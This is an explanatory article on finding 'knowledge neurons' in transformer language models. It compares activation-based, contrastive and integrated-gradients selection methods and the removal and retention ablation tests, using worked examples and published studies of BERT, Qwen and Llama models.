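# Finding knowledge neurons in transformer models: activation, integrated gradients and the random-neuron baseline

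## What is a knowledge neuron, and how would one test for it?

A knowledge neuron is a single unit in a transformer language model that a selection method has identified as expressing a particular fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, a study of BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in missing words. They searched 36,864 units and linked two to the Dublin fact. If facts are stored in a few units, an engineer could find and change a wrong or private fact without retraining the model, which Dai and colleagues tried on a small scale. Whether facts are stored this way is harder to establish than the name suggests.

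### Inside a transformer layer

Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for machine translation. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention module and a feed-forward network. The version of BERT that Dai's group used has twelve layers and 768 numbers in each vector.

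Attention moves information between positions in the text. From the vector at each position the module computes a query, a key and a value. The dot product of position A's query with position B's key determines how much A takes from B. A softmax function turns these products into weights that sum to one, and A receives the correspondingly weighted sum of the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

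Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector. In the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___", only attention can carry information about Ireland to the blank. Each entry in the query, key and value vectors is also a unit, and some researchers look for knowledge neurons among these units. But "neuron" without a qualifier means a unit of the feed-forward network.

The feed-forward network handles each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. In a typical transformer, the two matrices hold about two thirds of each layer's parameters, which is one reason to look for facts there.

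Neither module replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to that vector, so that, leaving aside some rescaling steps,

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added. An addition persists unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the sum into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

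### One neuron at a time

Write $x$ for the vector that arrives at a feed-forward network, $k_i$ for the $i$-th column of its first matrix and $v_i$ for the $i$-th row of its second. Up to constant terms, the output $o$ is then

$$h_i = f(x \cdot k_i), \qquad o = \sum_i h_i\, v_i .$$

Each $i$ is one neuron. Its activation $h_i$ is a number that is large when $x$ matches the pattern in $k_i$, and it sets how much of the vector $v_i$ is added to the running sum. In a toy network with three neurons and activations of 2, 0 and 0.5, the output would be $2v_1 + 0.5v_3$, and $v_2$ would contribute nothing for that token.

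Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, reserve "neuron" for the number output by the nonlinear function, while Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, use it for the pair of vectors on either side of that number, $k_i$ and $v_i$. The difference matters little because each activation has exactly one such pair.

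In a purely linear network, no single coordinate of the hidden vector would be special, because one could rotate the vector, undo the rotation in the next matrix and get the same output. The function $f$ breaks this symmetry because it acts on each number separately. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are therefore more likely to carry independent meaning, though this is not guaranteed.

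Many recent models use gating, which computes $h_i$ as a product of two terms. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) shows that the sum over $h_i v_i$ keeps its form, so the definition of a neuron used for BERT also applies to current models.

### Feed-forward networks as memories

The formula resembles a lookup table. A key-value memory compares an input with a list of keys and returns a blend of the values attached to the keys that match. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that a feed-forward network does almost the same, with $k_i$ as keys and $v_i$ as values. (These are separate from the keys and values of attention.) Unlike earlier neural memories, feed-forward networks don't force the matching weights to sum to one.

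To find out what the keys match, Geva and colleagues randomly sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of the 160 neurons, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6 per neuron, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the retrieved texts. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, patterns were more often about meaning. For example, one neuron in the top layer responded to passages about television shows.

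For the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each $v_i$ by the model's output matrix, which gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary. They then checked whether the top-ranked word matched the next word in the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched through layer 10, but from layer 11 the agreement rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. Most neurons still fail the check in these later layers. This may be partly because the method assumes that all layers encode words in the same way as the output does, an assumption the group itself called naïve.

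Another result from the same experiments fits poorly with the idea of one neuron per fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, or hundreds at once. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron in it, so most outputs were blends of several neurons' contributions. When the layer's top word did match a neuron's, it was a common word like "the" or "of" 60% of the time.

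The view that feed-forward layers act as memories has held up reasonably well in newer models. Ye and colleagues compared feed-forward neurons in models including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to break activations into simpler parts. They tested whether a few units are enough to detect a concept such as sentiment. Neurons from Gemma-2-2B scored 0.827 and autoencoder features scored 0.846, but a transformer with random weights scored 0.798, so a good score is weak evidence that the units came to represent the concept through training.

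### From patterns to facts

Texts ending in "substitutes" and passages about television are patterns rather than facts, and Geva and colleagues did not test for facts. Dai and colleagues adopted the interpretation of feed-forward layers as memories and went further, hypothesizing that "factual knowledge is stored in FFN memories", where FFN stands for feed-forward network. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, trace the same history but object to this hypothesis. In their view, these layers hold patterns of word use that don't amount to knowledge.

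Testing the hypothesis requires a working definition of a fact, usually a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Fabio Petroni and colleagues built LAMA, a widely used test, from such triples. They rewrote each triple as a sentence with the object missing and measured how highly a model ranked the right word against all other candidates. Dai and colleagues also used fill-in-the-blank sentences. They counted a model as knowing the capital of Ireland if it filled the blank with "Dublin", and they tracked the probability it gave to "Dublin" when they interfered with neurons.

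This test is convenient but limited. The answer has to be a single word, and a model may produce the correct word without having stored the fact. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of such tests, reports that BERT could predict some answers from superficial word cues, and that its accuracy fell steeply when researchers added a negation or an irrelevant statement to the prompt. A neuron that raises the probability of "Dublin" might therefore be responding to such cues.

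### Taking neurons out, or leaving only them in

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with a fixed value, usually zero, so that it no longer carries information about the input. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses a typical method, setting the chosen activations to zero at every token position except the first. This removes the chosen neurons' terms $h_i v_i$ from the sum for $o$. Zeroing the vectors $v_i$ in the model's weights removes the same terms permanently.

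Setting a neuron to zero can give misleading results. It can instead be set to its average activation, its activation on some unrelated input, or the constant that does the least harm. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement hurts a model. It deletes information the model was using, and it may also insert a value that gives later layers false information, an effect they call spoofing. They measured both on a task in which GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, must name the person who receives an object. For the median component, the least harmful constant caused only 11.1% of the damage that zero caused, and the rest of the damage from zero was spoofing. Their components were whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. The problem is probably milder for single feed-forward neurons, because many of them are at or near zero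 on most inputs.

Ablation allows two tests of a selected set of neurons $S$. In a removal test the researcher ablates $S$ and keeps everything else. In a retention test the researcher keeps $S$ and ablates the rest of the group under study, which may be one layer or every feed-forward neuron in the model. For a single layer and replacement by zero, the outputs are

$$o_{\text{removal}} = \sum_{i \notin S} h_i v_i, \qquad o_{\text{retention}} = \sum_{i \in S} h_i v_i .$$

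Removal shows whether the neurons are needed, and retention shows whether they are enough. A neuron can pass one test and fail the other. If two neurons each add enough to the running sum to produce "Dublin", removing just one doesn't change the answer, so a removal test would wrongly dismiss it. Such duplication does occur, and *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) cites earlier work on "degenerate" neurons, several of which carry the same fact. Later layers can also make up for a loss, an effect that Ferrando and colleagues describe as self-repair. Conversely, a neuron that helps with every question about capitals may be needed for "Dublin" but far from enough to produce it.

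Retention is the harsher test because keeping only five of the 3,072 neurons in a BERT layer gives the next layer a vector unlike those it received in training. If the model fails, the five neurons may have lacked the information, or the rest of the network may only have been unable to use it. A success is more informative, provided the accuracy is above chance, the score a model would get if it ignored its input and, for example, always gave the same answer.

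Yona and colleagues tested both need and sufficiency in a recent experiment, although neither of their tests exactly matches the two above. They picked one neuron for each of 200 well-known people and places in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 cut a normalised score for recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, but left the score for facts about Trump at 0.996. By their criteria, 131 of the 200 neurons had this kind of selective effect. However, flipping the sign is a stronger intervention than removing the neuron, because it adds the opposite of $v_i$ to the running sum, so the result doesn't strictly show that the neuron was needed.

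To test sufficiency, they replaced the name in each question with a placeholder, gave the placeholder the vector of an average entity, and activated the neuron for the named entity. A correct answer appeared among the model's top five words in 63.3% of 109 questions, against 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. All other neurons kept running, so this shows that activating one neuron can be enough for an intact network to identify the entity in the question, but not that the neuron could answer alone. The effects were weaker in the six other models they examined.

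### Active, influential or storing

Someone who calls a unit the knowledge neuron for Dublin may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The mildest claim is that the neuron is active when the model uses the fact. Recording activations is enough to check this. The two Dublin neurons that Dai and colleagues found had an average activation of 6.36 on a sentence about a trip to Ireland's capital and largest city, with "Dublin" blanked out, and −0.30 on a tourist blurb that named both Ireland and Dublin but didn't say that Dublin is the capital.

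A stronger claim is that the neuron influences the answer. Activity alone isn't enough to show this. If $u$ is the output vector for the word "Dublin", the neuron adds $h_i\,(v_i \cdot u)$ directly to that word's score. When $v_i$ is at right angles to $u$, even a huge activation adds nothing directly, though the neuron may still affect the score through later layers. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* ranked neurons both by correlation and by intervening on them, and the two methods agreed on the responsible neuron in only one of five models. Removing a neuron tests its influence better than any record of its activations.

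The strongest claim, which the name "knowledge neuron" suggests, is that the neuron's own weights store the link between Ireland and Dublin. Showing that a neuron influences the model's output doesn't establish this either. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares influential neurons to highway signs, which redirect a lot of traffic without containing any of the destinations. Testing for storage directly requires knowing where the fact is, and nobody knows this for an ordinary trained model. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, got around this by training new information into weights they had chosen beforehand, so they could check whether the selection methods found those weights.

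## How does activation-based selection pick neurons?

The simplest way to look for knowledge neurons is to run a model on the relevant prompts and pick the most active neurons. High activity alone doesn't show that a neuron influences the answer, and how often the method finds influential neurons depends on how the researcher scores activity.

### From recorded activations to a shortlist

The basic procedure has four steps:

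1. Run the model on prompts that call for the knowledge, such as several wordings of the question about Ireland's capital, and record every activation $h_i$.
2. Average each neuron's activations over token positions and then over prompts, which leaves one number per neuron.
3. Rank the neurons by that number.
4. Keep the top share, often 1%.

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, used a version of this procedure on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models for mathematics and for programming. For the mathematics models, they recorded feed-forward activations on 800 school-level word problems, took the absolute values and averaged them over the tokens of each prompt. They did the same for 800 reading-comprehension questions and 800 everyday conversations, to distinguish neurons for mathematics from neurons that are active on any text.

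Ranking neurons by raw or absolute activation can produce different shortlists. In a gated model, $h_i$ can be strongly negative, and a neuron at −5 adds $-5v_i$ to the running sum, which may matter as much as an activation of +5. A raw ranking puts this neuron last, while an absolute ranking puts it near the top. Raw values can also cancel in the average, so a neuron that alternates between +5 and −5 looks inactive. Absolute values discard the sign, so a neuron at +3 on one kind of text and −3 on another has the same average magnitude on both, even though its raw activation separates them perfectly.

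Token positions matter because a neuron may respond to a single word. If its activation is 6.0 at "Ireland" and zero at the other five tokens of a prompt, its average is 1.0, and a researcher who records only the last token will miss it unless that token is "Ireland". *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) used the last token to look for units that respond to language, but averaged over all tokens to look for units involved in arithmetic or in reasoning about other people's beliefs.

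Neurons can be ranked within each layer or across the whole network. Chang and colleagues took the same percentage from every layer, as did Siam's group, who wanted all layers to stay equally wide after they removed neurons. This method selects neurons even from layers that may have nothing to do with the fact. AlKhamissi's group ranked all units together, which lets the selected units cluster where the differences are greatest, but with plain activations it would favour the layers with the largest activations.

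### Three ways to score a neuron

The plain score is the average activation over $N$ prompts, where $h_i(p)$ is the neuron's activation on prompt $p$ after averaging over tokens:

$$s_i^{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} h_i(p)$$

This ignores how much the neuron writes. Its contribution to the layer's output is the vector $h_i v_i$, so a modest activation with a long $v_i$ can add more than a large activation with a short one. Chang's group therefore multiplied the two sizes and averaged over the $T$ tokens of the passage they were studying:

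$$s_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |h_{i,t}|\,\lVert v_i\rVert$$

The norm-weighted score has a mathematical advantage over the plain score. In a gated network, doubling the weights that produce one of the two factors in $h_i$ and halving $v_i$ leaves the model's output unchanged. This doubles the plain score but doesn't affect the norm-weighted score. The norm-weighted score still ignores direction, so a neuron that pushes the model towards "Dublin" gets the same score as one that pushes equally hard away from it.

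Contrastive scores address a different weakness, which is that many neurons are active on almost everything. They compare the target prompts with a set of control prompts. Siam's group used

$$s_i^{\text{contrast}} = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{target}}-\mu_i^{\text{control}}}{\sigma_i+\epsilon},$$

where the two $\mu_i$ are the neuron's mean activations on target and control prompts, $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation over all prompts of both kinds, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AlKhamissi's group used a close relative, the $t$-value from Welch's test, which divides the same difference by its standard error.

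Siam's group then removed the lowest-ranked neurons to see how far they could shrink a model. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% reduced the larger mathematics model's accuracy only from 94.5% to 92.2%. Deleting low-scoring neurons did less harm than deleting random ones in all four models and at every level of removal, although the group drew only two random sets. Deleting roughly the top 10% destroyed performance. The comparison with random neurons is better evidence for the score than this collapse, because damage unrelated to mathematics can also make a model collapse.

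### A worked example

This invented example compares two neurons on ten prompts that ask for a fact and ten control prompts. Neuron A activates at 6.0 on all twenty prompts. Neuron B activates at 0.8 on the fact prompts and zero on the controls. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.40. Zeroing A lowers this to 0.395, and zeroing B lowers it to 0.25.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
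| Mean activation on the fact's prompts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Mean activation on control prompts | 6.0 | 0 |
| Contrastive score | 0 | 2.0 |
| Fall in the answer's probability when zeroed | 0.005 | 0.15 |

Plain activation selects A, although B affects the answer thirty times as much. Weighting by the norm of $v_i$ would select B only if B's vector were more than 7.5 times as long as A's. The contrastive score selects B. A's mean activation is the same on target and control prompts, so its score is zero. B's means differ by 0.8 and its standard deviation over the twenty prompts is 0.4, so its score is 2.0, the highest possible with equal numbers of target and control prompts.

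The contrastive score works well in this example because the selective neuron is also the influential one. Dividing by the standard deviation removes all information about the activation's size, so a neuron with an activation of 0.008 on the fact's prompts and zero elsewhere would also score 2.0, even if it added almost nothing to the output. The score also depends on the controls. A neuron that is active on every question about capital cities gets the maximum score if the controls are cooking recipes but zero if they are questions about other capitals, even if the model can't produce "Dublin" without it.

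Activation-based selection also ranks so many neurons that some will separate two small sets of prompts by luck and end up at the top. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured this for neurons that respond to particular concepts, such as Paris. In a representative model, the selected neurons' activations differed between text about the concept and other text by about 6 standard deviations on the prompts used for selection, but by only about 2 on new prompts. Several concepts did worse than a baseline of made-up ones. When they held one of the most selective neurons at a fixed value, the model's text got worse but didn't turn to the concept.

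Wu's group ranked neurons for particular languages in two ways, by difference in activation and by activation multiplied by a gradient, and ablated the top fraction under each ranking. Ablation did more damage for some languages than for others under the gradient-based ranking, and this asymmetry reversed under the activation-based ranking.

### Outliers and the "language network"

Neuron A is a mild example of a pattern in real models, where a few units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, whatever the prompt. Selecting neurons by plain activation will tend to pick these units for any fact. Even storing their values with less precision, as engineers do to save memory, can ruin a model's performance. If a method selects such units and the researcher then zeroes them, the model breaks down, which looks like proof that the method found something important.

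Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) argue in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that this could explain a prominent result from AlKhamissi's group. The group had borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to locate the brain's language areas, which compares responses to sentences with responses to strings of non-words. They gave models 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and selected the 1% of units with the highest $t$-values. These units were entries in the residual stream after each layer, not feed-forward neurons. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 131,072 of them, so the top 1% is about 1,310 units.

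Across ten models, zeroing these language units clearly reduced scores on tests of grammar and language understanding, even when as few as 0.125% of all units were zeroed. Zeroing random units had little effect. For example, the intact models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" without its language units, but completed the sentence correctly with the same number of random units zeroed. AlKhamissi and colleagues concluded that the models contain a specialised language network like the brain's.

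Hanna's group objects to both the selection method and the random control. A method based on activation differences is prone to select outliers because their values are so large, and zeroing outliers can itself damage the model. The damage in the experiment could therefore come from losing outliers, even if the model has no language network. The random control doesn't rule this out, because a random sample can easily miss the outliers. If a model had 20 outliers among its 131,072 units, fewer than one in five random 1% samples would contain any.

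The claim about selection is less convincing than the claim about damage. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 also multiplies the difference between its means and the standard error by 20, so its $t$-value stays the same. Large activations alone therefore can't get a unit onto AlKhamissi's list, though they could if units were ranked by a plain average or an unstandardised difference. To be selected, an outlier would have to respond reliably more strongly to sentences than to non-words. Some may well do so, and zeroing a handful could be enough to wreck the model. Zeroing an entry in the residual stream is also harsher than zeroing a feed-forward neuron, because it deletes everything that earlier layers have added to that entry.

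AlKhamissi and colleagues report that models without their language units could no longer do any task posed in words. This could mean that the models had lost the ability to read or that they had suffered general damage. Another of the group's results is harder to attribute to outliers. The selected units responded more strongly to new sentences than to arithmetic or computer code, and random units didn't show the same pattern.

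Hanna's group looked for a language network using a different method. In five models, they found the circuit for each of ten tasks, meaning a small set of connections that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance when activations from an altered prompt replace everything else. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five tested its use, such as recalling a country's capital. The circuits for two form tasks had a median overlap of 0.15, only slightly above the 0.11 between a form task and a use task. This is evidence against a single network for language. But circuits for form tasks worked better on other form tasks than on use tasks, which suggests that they share some mechanisms.

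### The nearest thing to a reply

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an answer from the network's proposers. Greta Tuckute co-authored both this paper and the language-network study. The paper doesn't cite Hanna's group, but it does check for outliers. The researchers applied the same selection method to pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, covering 67 points of English grammar in seven models. For each point they selected the top 1% of units twice, from separate halves of the data, and the two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units. They then took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical". If the method just picked units with large or variable activations, it should have picked the same units whatever the labels. The overlap fell to 1.03%,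 about what chance would give.

This largely answers the claim that outliers get selected because of their size. Ablating the selected units lowered accuracy on held-out sentences by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Gemma. To address the problem with zeroing, the group also replaced activations with their mean, and ablating the selected units still did more harm. With 5% of units ablated, the selected ones made little more difference than random ones (15.2 points against 12.7). The group ran these tests on units for points of grammar and did not repeat the check on the original comparison of sentences with non-words, so outliers may still have caused much of the original breakdown.

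Badr AlKhamissi and Martin Schrimpf, who also worked on the language-network study, have since reported trouble with the method outside language. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) used it to look for units involved in mathematics and in reasoning about others' beliefs, in models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Zeroing the top 1% did not reduce performance significantly more than zeroing random units or the least active ones. On one mathematics test, zeroing the least active units reduced performance most. Zeroing the units selected for mathematics also harmed reasoning about beliefs more than zeroing the units selected for beliefs. The stimuli may partly explain these results, since the comparison for beliefs used only ten stories of each kind, but the researchers also question whether such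 comparisons find units that matter causally.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found better evidence for specialised language neurons by using gradients, rather than activation, to estimate how much each feed-forward neuron affects the answer. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Ablating the top 0.1% of neurons for one language task reduced accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on reasoning tasks by less than 0.5%. The overall pattern was similar whether they replaced activations with zero, with their mean or with values from an altered prompt. The models could still reason in words, so the damage was not general. AlKhamissi's group may therefore have been right that models have parts specialised for language, even though their ablation experiment was weak evidence.

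### Why researchers still use it

Activation-based selection takes little compute. Running the model once per prompt gives every neuron's activations, whereas ablating neurons one at a time requires another run for every neuron on every prompt. Activation-based selection also needs no gradients, which take extra computation and memory. Wu's group ran out of memory when they computed gradient-based scores for models with 14 billion or more parameters, until they changed which gradients the software stored.

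Activation-based selection also doesn't need a correct answer. Gradient-based scores measure a neuron's effect on a chosen output, such as the probability of "Dublin", but a string of non-words has no correct continuation. A researcher can still record activations on such a string, as well as on conversations, stories or any other text the model can process.

The drawback is that the score doesn't take the answer into account. Dai's group used plain activation as a baseline and found that it picked neurons with much less influence on the model's answers than their own method did. When Chang's group tested the norm-weighted score on information whose location they knew, it beat random selection, but most of the other methods they tried usually did better.

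## How does integrated-gradient selection pick neurons?

Integrated gradients scores a neuron by adding up how the model's answer changes as the neuron's activation rises from a reference value, usually zero, to its actual value. The score depends on the answer, so a neuron that pushes the model towards "Dublin" scores above zero and one that pushes it away scores below zero. Dai and colleagues found the first knowledge neurons this way. Researchers can raise activations one neuron at a time or across a whole layer together, and the two versions can rank neurons very differently.

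### The original method

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to explain a network's output in terms of its inputs, for example to find the pixels that made an image classifier label a photo "fireboat". The ordinary gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each input, is misleading when the output has levelled off. For example, a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives the input no credit, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

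Their solution is to measure the slope at many points between a reference input $x'$ and the actual input $x$. The score of input $i$ is the average slope along the way, multiplied by the distance that input $i$ travels:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The network receives the reference at $\alpha=0$ and the actual input at $\alpha=1$. In between, every entry has moved a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the reference to the input. In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

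The reference point defines what it means for an input to be absent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image, or vectors of zeros in place of words. If the reference is a black image, a black pixel in the input stays the same along the whole path, so its score is zero even if the classifier relies on that pixel being dark.

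The scores also have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the change in output:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

If a classifier gives "fireboat" a probability of 0.9 for the photo and zero for the black image, the pixel scores sum to 0.9. This is why *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) treats each score as one input's share of the change. A computer approximates the integral by adding up slopes at a limited number of points. Sundararajan's group found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the right total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the total and adding points if it is off.

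Any smooth path from the reference to the input produces scores with the right total, so completeness doesn't determine a unique set of scores. The argument for the straight line is that two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values should get equal scores, and only the straight line guarantees this for every network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that proofs of this kind fix the class of methods in advance. Such proofs make the straight line a reasonable default, but don't show that its scores are the only correct ones.

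### From inputs to neurons

Nothing in the formula requires $x$ to be the input of the whole network. Dai and colleagues applied it to the activations of feed-forward neurons at the position of the blank, and used the probability of the correct word as the output. Write $w_i$ for the neuron's actual activation, $P(w)$ for the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron has activation $w$, and $P'$ for the slope of that function. With zero as the reference, the score and its 20-step approximation are

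$$\text{Attr}(w_i) = w_i\int_0^1 P'(\alpha w_i)\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{w_i}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} P'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\,w_i\right).$$

The integrated-gradient score accounts for the direction in which a neuron pushes the answer, unlike the activation scores. It stays the same if a neuron's activation is doubled and $v_i$ is halved, as does the norm-weighted score. This is a case of what *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* calls affine scale invariance.

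A hypothetical neuron shows why the path matters. Suppose $P(w) = 1 - e^{-w}$ and the neuron's activation is 5. The probability is already close to its limit of 1, so the slope at 5 is only 0.0067.

| Calculation | Score |
|---|---|
| True change in probability between 0 and 5 | 0.993 |
| Slope at 5, multiplied by 5 | 0.034 |
| 20-step sum with the slope at the end of each step | 0.874 |
| 50-step sum with the slope at the end of each step | 0.944 |
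| 20-step sum with the slope in the middle of each step | 0.991 |

Multiplying the gradient by the activation misses nearly all of the neuron's effect. The 20-step sum in the formula above captures most of it but falls 12% short, because it uses the slope at the end of each step, where the curve is always flatter than at the start. Measuring the slope in the middle of each step removes almost all of this error without extra computation.

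### From scores to a shortlist

Dai's group needed several wordings of each fact. They took them from ParaRel, a collection of sentence templates written by experts, and used 34 relations with an average of 8.63 templates each. For each fact they then went through these steps:

1. Fill the subject into each template and leave the answer blank.
2. Compute the score of every feed-forward neuron on each prompt.
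3. On each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score on that prompt.
4. Keep only the neurons that pass step 3 on more than 70% of the prompts.
5. Raise or lower the 70% in steps of five percentage points, separately for each relation, until facts have between two and five neurons on average.

Suppose a fact has nine prompts and the highest score on one of them is 0.30. A neuron must then score more than 0.06 to pass on that prompt. A neuron that passes on seven of the nine prompts (78%) gets onto the final list, but one that passes on six (67%) gets on only if step 5 lowers the requirement to 65%.

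Step 4 is meant to remove any neurons on the first shortlist that respond to grammar or to particular words in the prompt. Dai and colleagues assumed that the shortlisted neurons of this kind would change with the wording, while neurons for the fact would stay the same. But every prompt for the Dublin fact is about Ireland and its capital, so a neuron that raises the probability of "Dublin" after any mention of Ireland would pass on all of them, as would one that favours the names of capitals in general.

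The final lists had 4.13 neurons on average, but this isn't evidence that a fact depends on about four neurons, because step 5 keeps the average between two and five. The threshold in step 3 is relative, so at least one neuron passes on every prompt where any score is positive, even if all the scores are tiny. It also excludes every neuron with a negative score, although removing one of those could raise the probability of the right answer as much as removing a selected neuron lowers it.

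A left-to-right language model has no blank to fill, so researchers usually score its neurons at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

### One neuron at a time or a whole layer

Suppose that only neuron $i$ moves, while all the others in its layer keep their actual activations. By the chain rule, the derivative of $P(\alpha w_i)$ with respect to $\alpha$ is $w_i P'(\alpha w_i)$, which is exactly what the formula for the score integrates. The integral of a derivative is the difference between the two ends, so

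$$\text{Attr}(w_i) = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha}P(\alpha w_i)\,d\alpha = P(w_i) - P(0).$$

The first term is the probability of "Dublin" in the intact model, and the second is its probability after the researcher sets this one neuron to zero. So in this version, a neuron's integrated-gradients score is the effect of ablating that neuron alone. Running the model once with the neuron and once without it gives this score exactly, while the 20 gradients only approximate it. If the researcher then removes the selected neurons and measures the fall in the same probability on the same prompts, the test partly repeats the measurement that selected them.

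The alternative is to scale the whole layer. Chang and colleagues describe integrated gradients in this form. If $w$ is the vector of all activations in the layer, every entry rises from zero by the same fraction at the same time:

$$\text{Attr}^{\text{joint}}_i = w_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha w)}{\partial w_i}\,d\alpha$$

These scores are complete for the layer, so their sum equals the fall in probability when the researcher zeroes the entire layer. They also take much less computation, because one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the neurons in a layer.

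Dai and colleagues give equations that scale one neuron's activation at a time and hold the others fixed, but they almost certainly scaled whole layers at once. They needed 13.3 seconds on average to find the neurons for a fact with nine prompts. Scaling 36,864 neurons one at a time, with 20 steps on each prompt, would take 6.6 million gradient computations, or about 500,000 per second, which is implausible for the V100 graphics processors they used. Scaling the twelve layers one at a time would take 2,160. If they did scale whole layers, their scores don't equal the effects of zeroing single neurons.

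Three small functions of two neurons, $a$ and $b$, show how far apart the two versions can be.

| Output | Activations | Scores when each moves alone | Scores when both move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1-(1-a)(1-b)$ | $a=1,\ b=1$ | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $ab$ | $a=1,\ b=1$ | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $\min(a,b)$ | $a=1,\ b=3$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

In the first row, either neuron is enough to produce the answer. While $b$ stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of $a$, so the slope with respect to $a$ is zero along the whole path and $a$ scores zero. The same holds for $b$. A researcher who scores neurons one at a time would therefore discard both, even though removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. When $a$ and $b$ rise together, the slope with respect to each is $1-\alpha$, which averages 0.5, so each neuron scores 0.5.

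In the second row, the answer needs both neurons. Removing either one destroys the output, so each scores 1 on its own, and the scores add up to twice the actual change. The joint scores are 0.5 each, as in the first row, so they can't distinguish two neurons that back each other up from two that are both essential.

Sundararajan and colleagues use the third function to compare their method with the Shapley-Shubik method from economics, which would give each input 0.5. They consider the choice between the two answers subjective. The difference matters for ablation, though. $b$ gets no credit on the joint path because $a$ is smaller at every step, but setting $b$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. A neuron with a joint score of zero can therefore still be necessary for the output.

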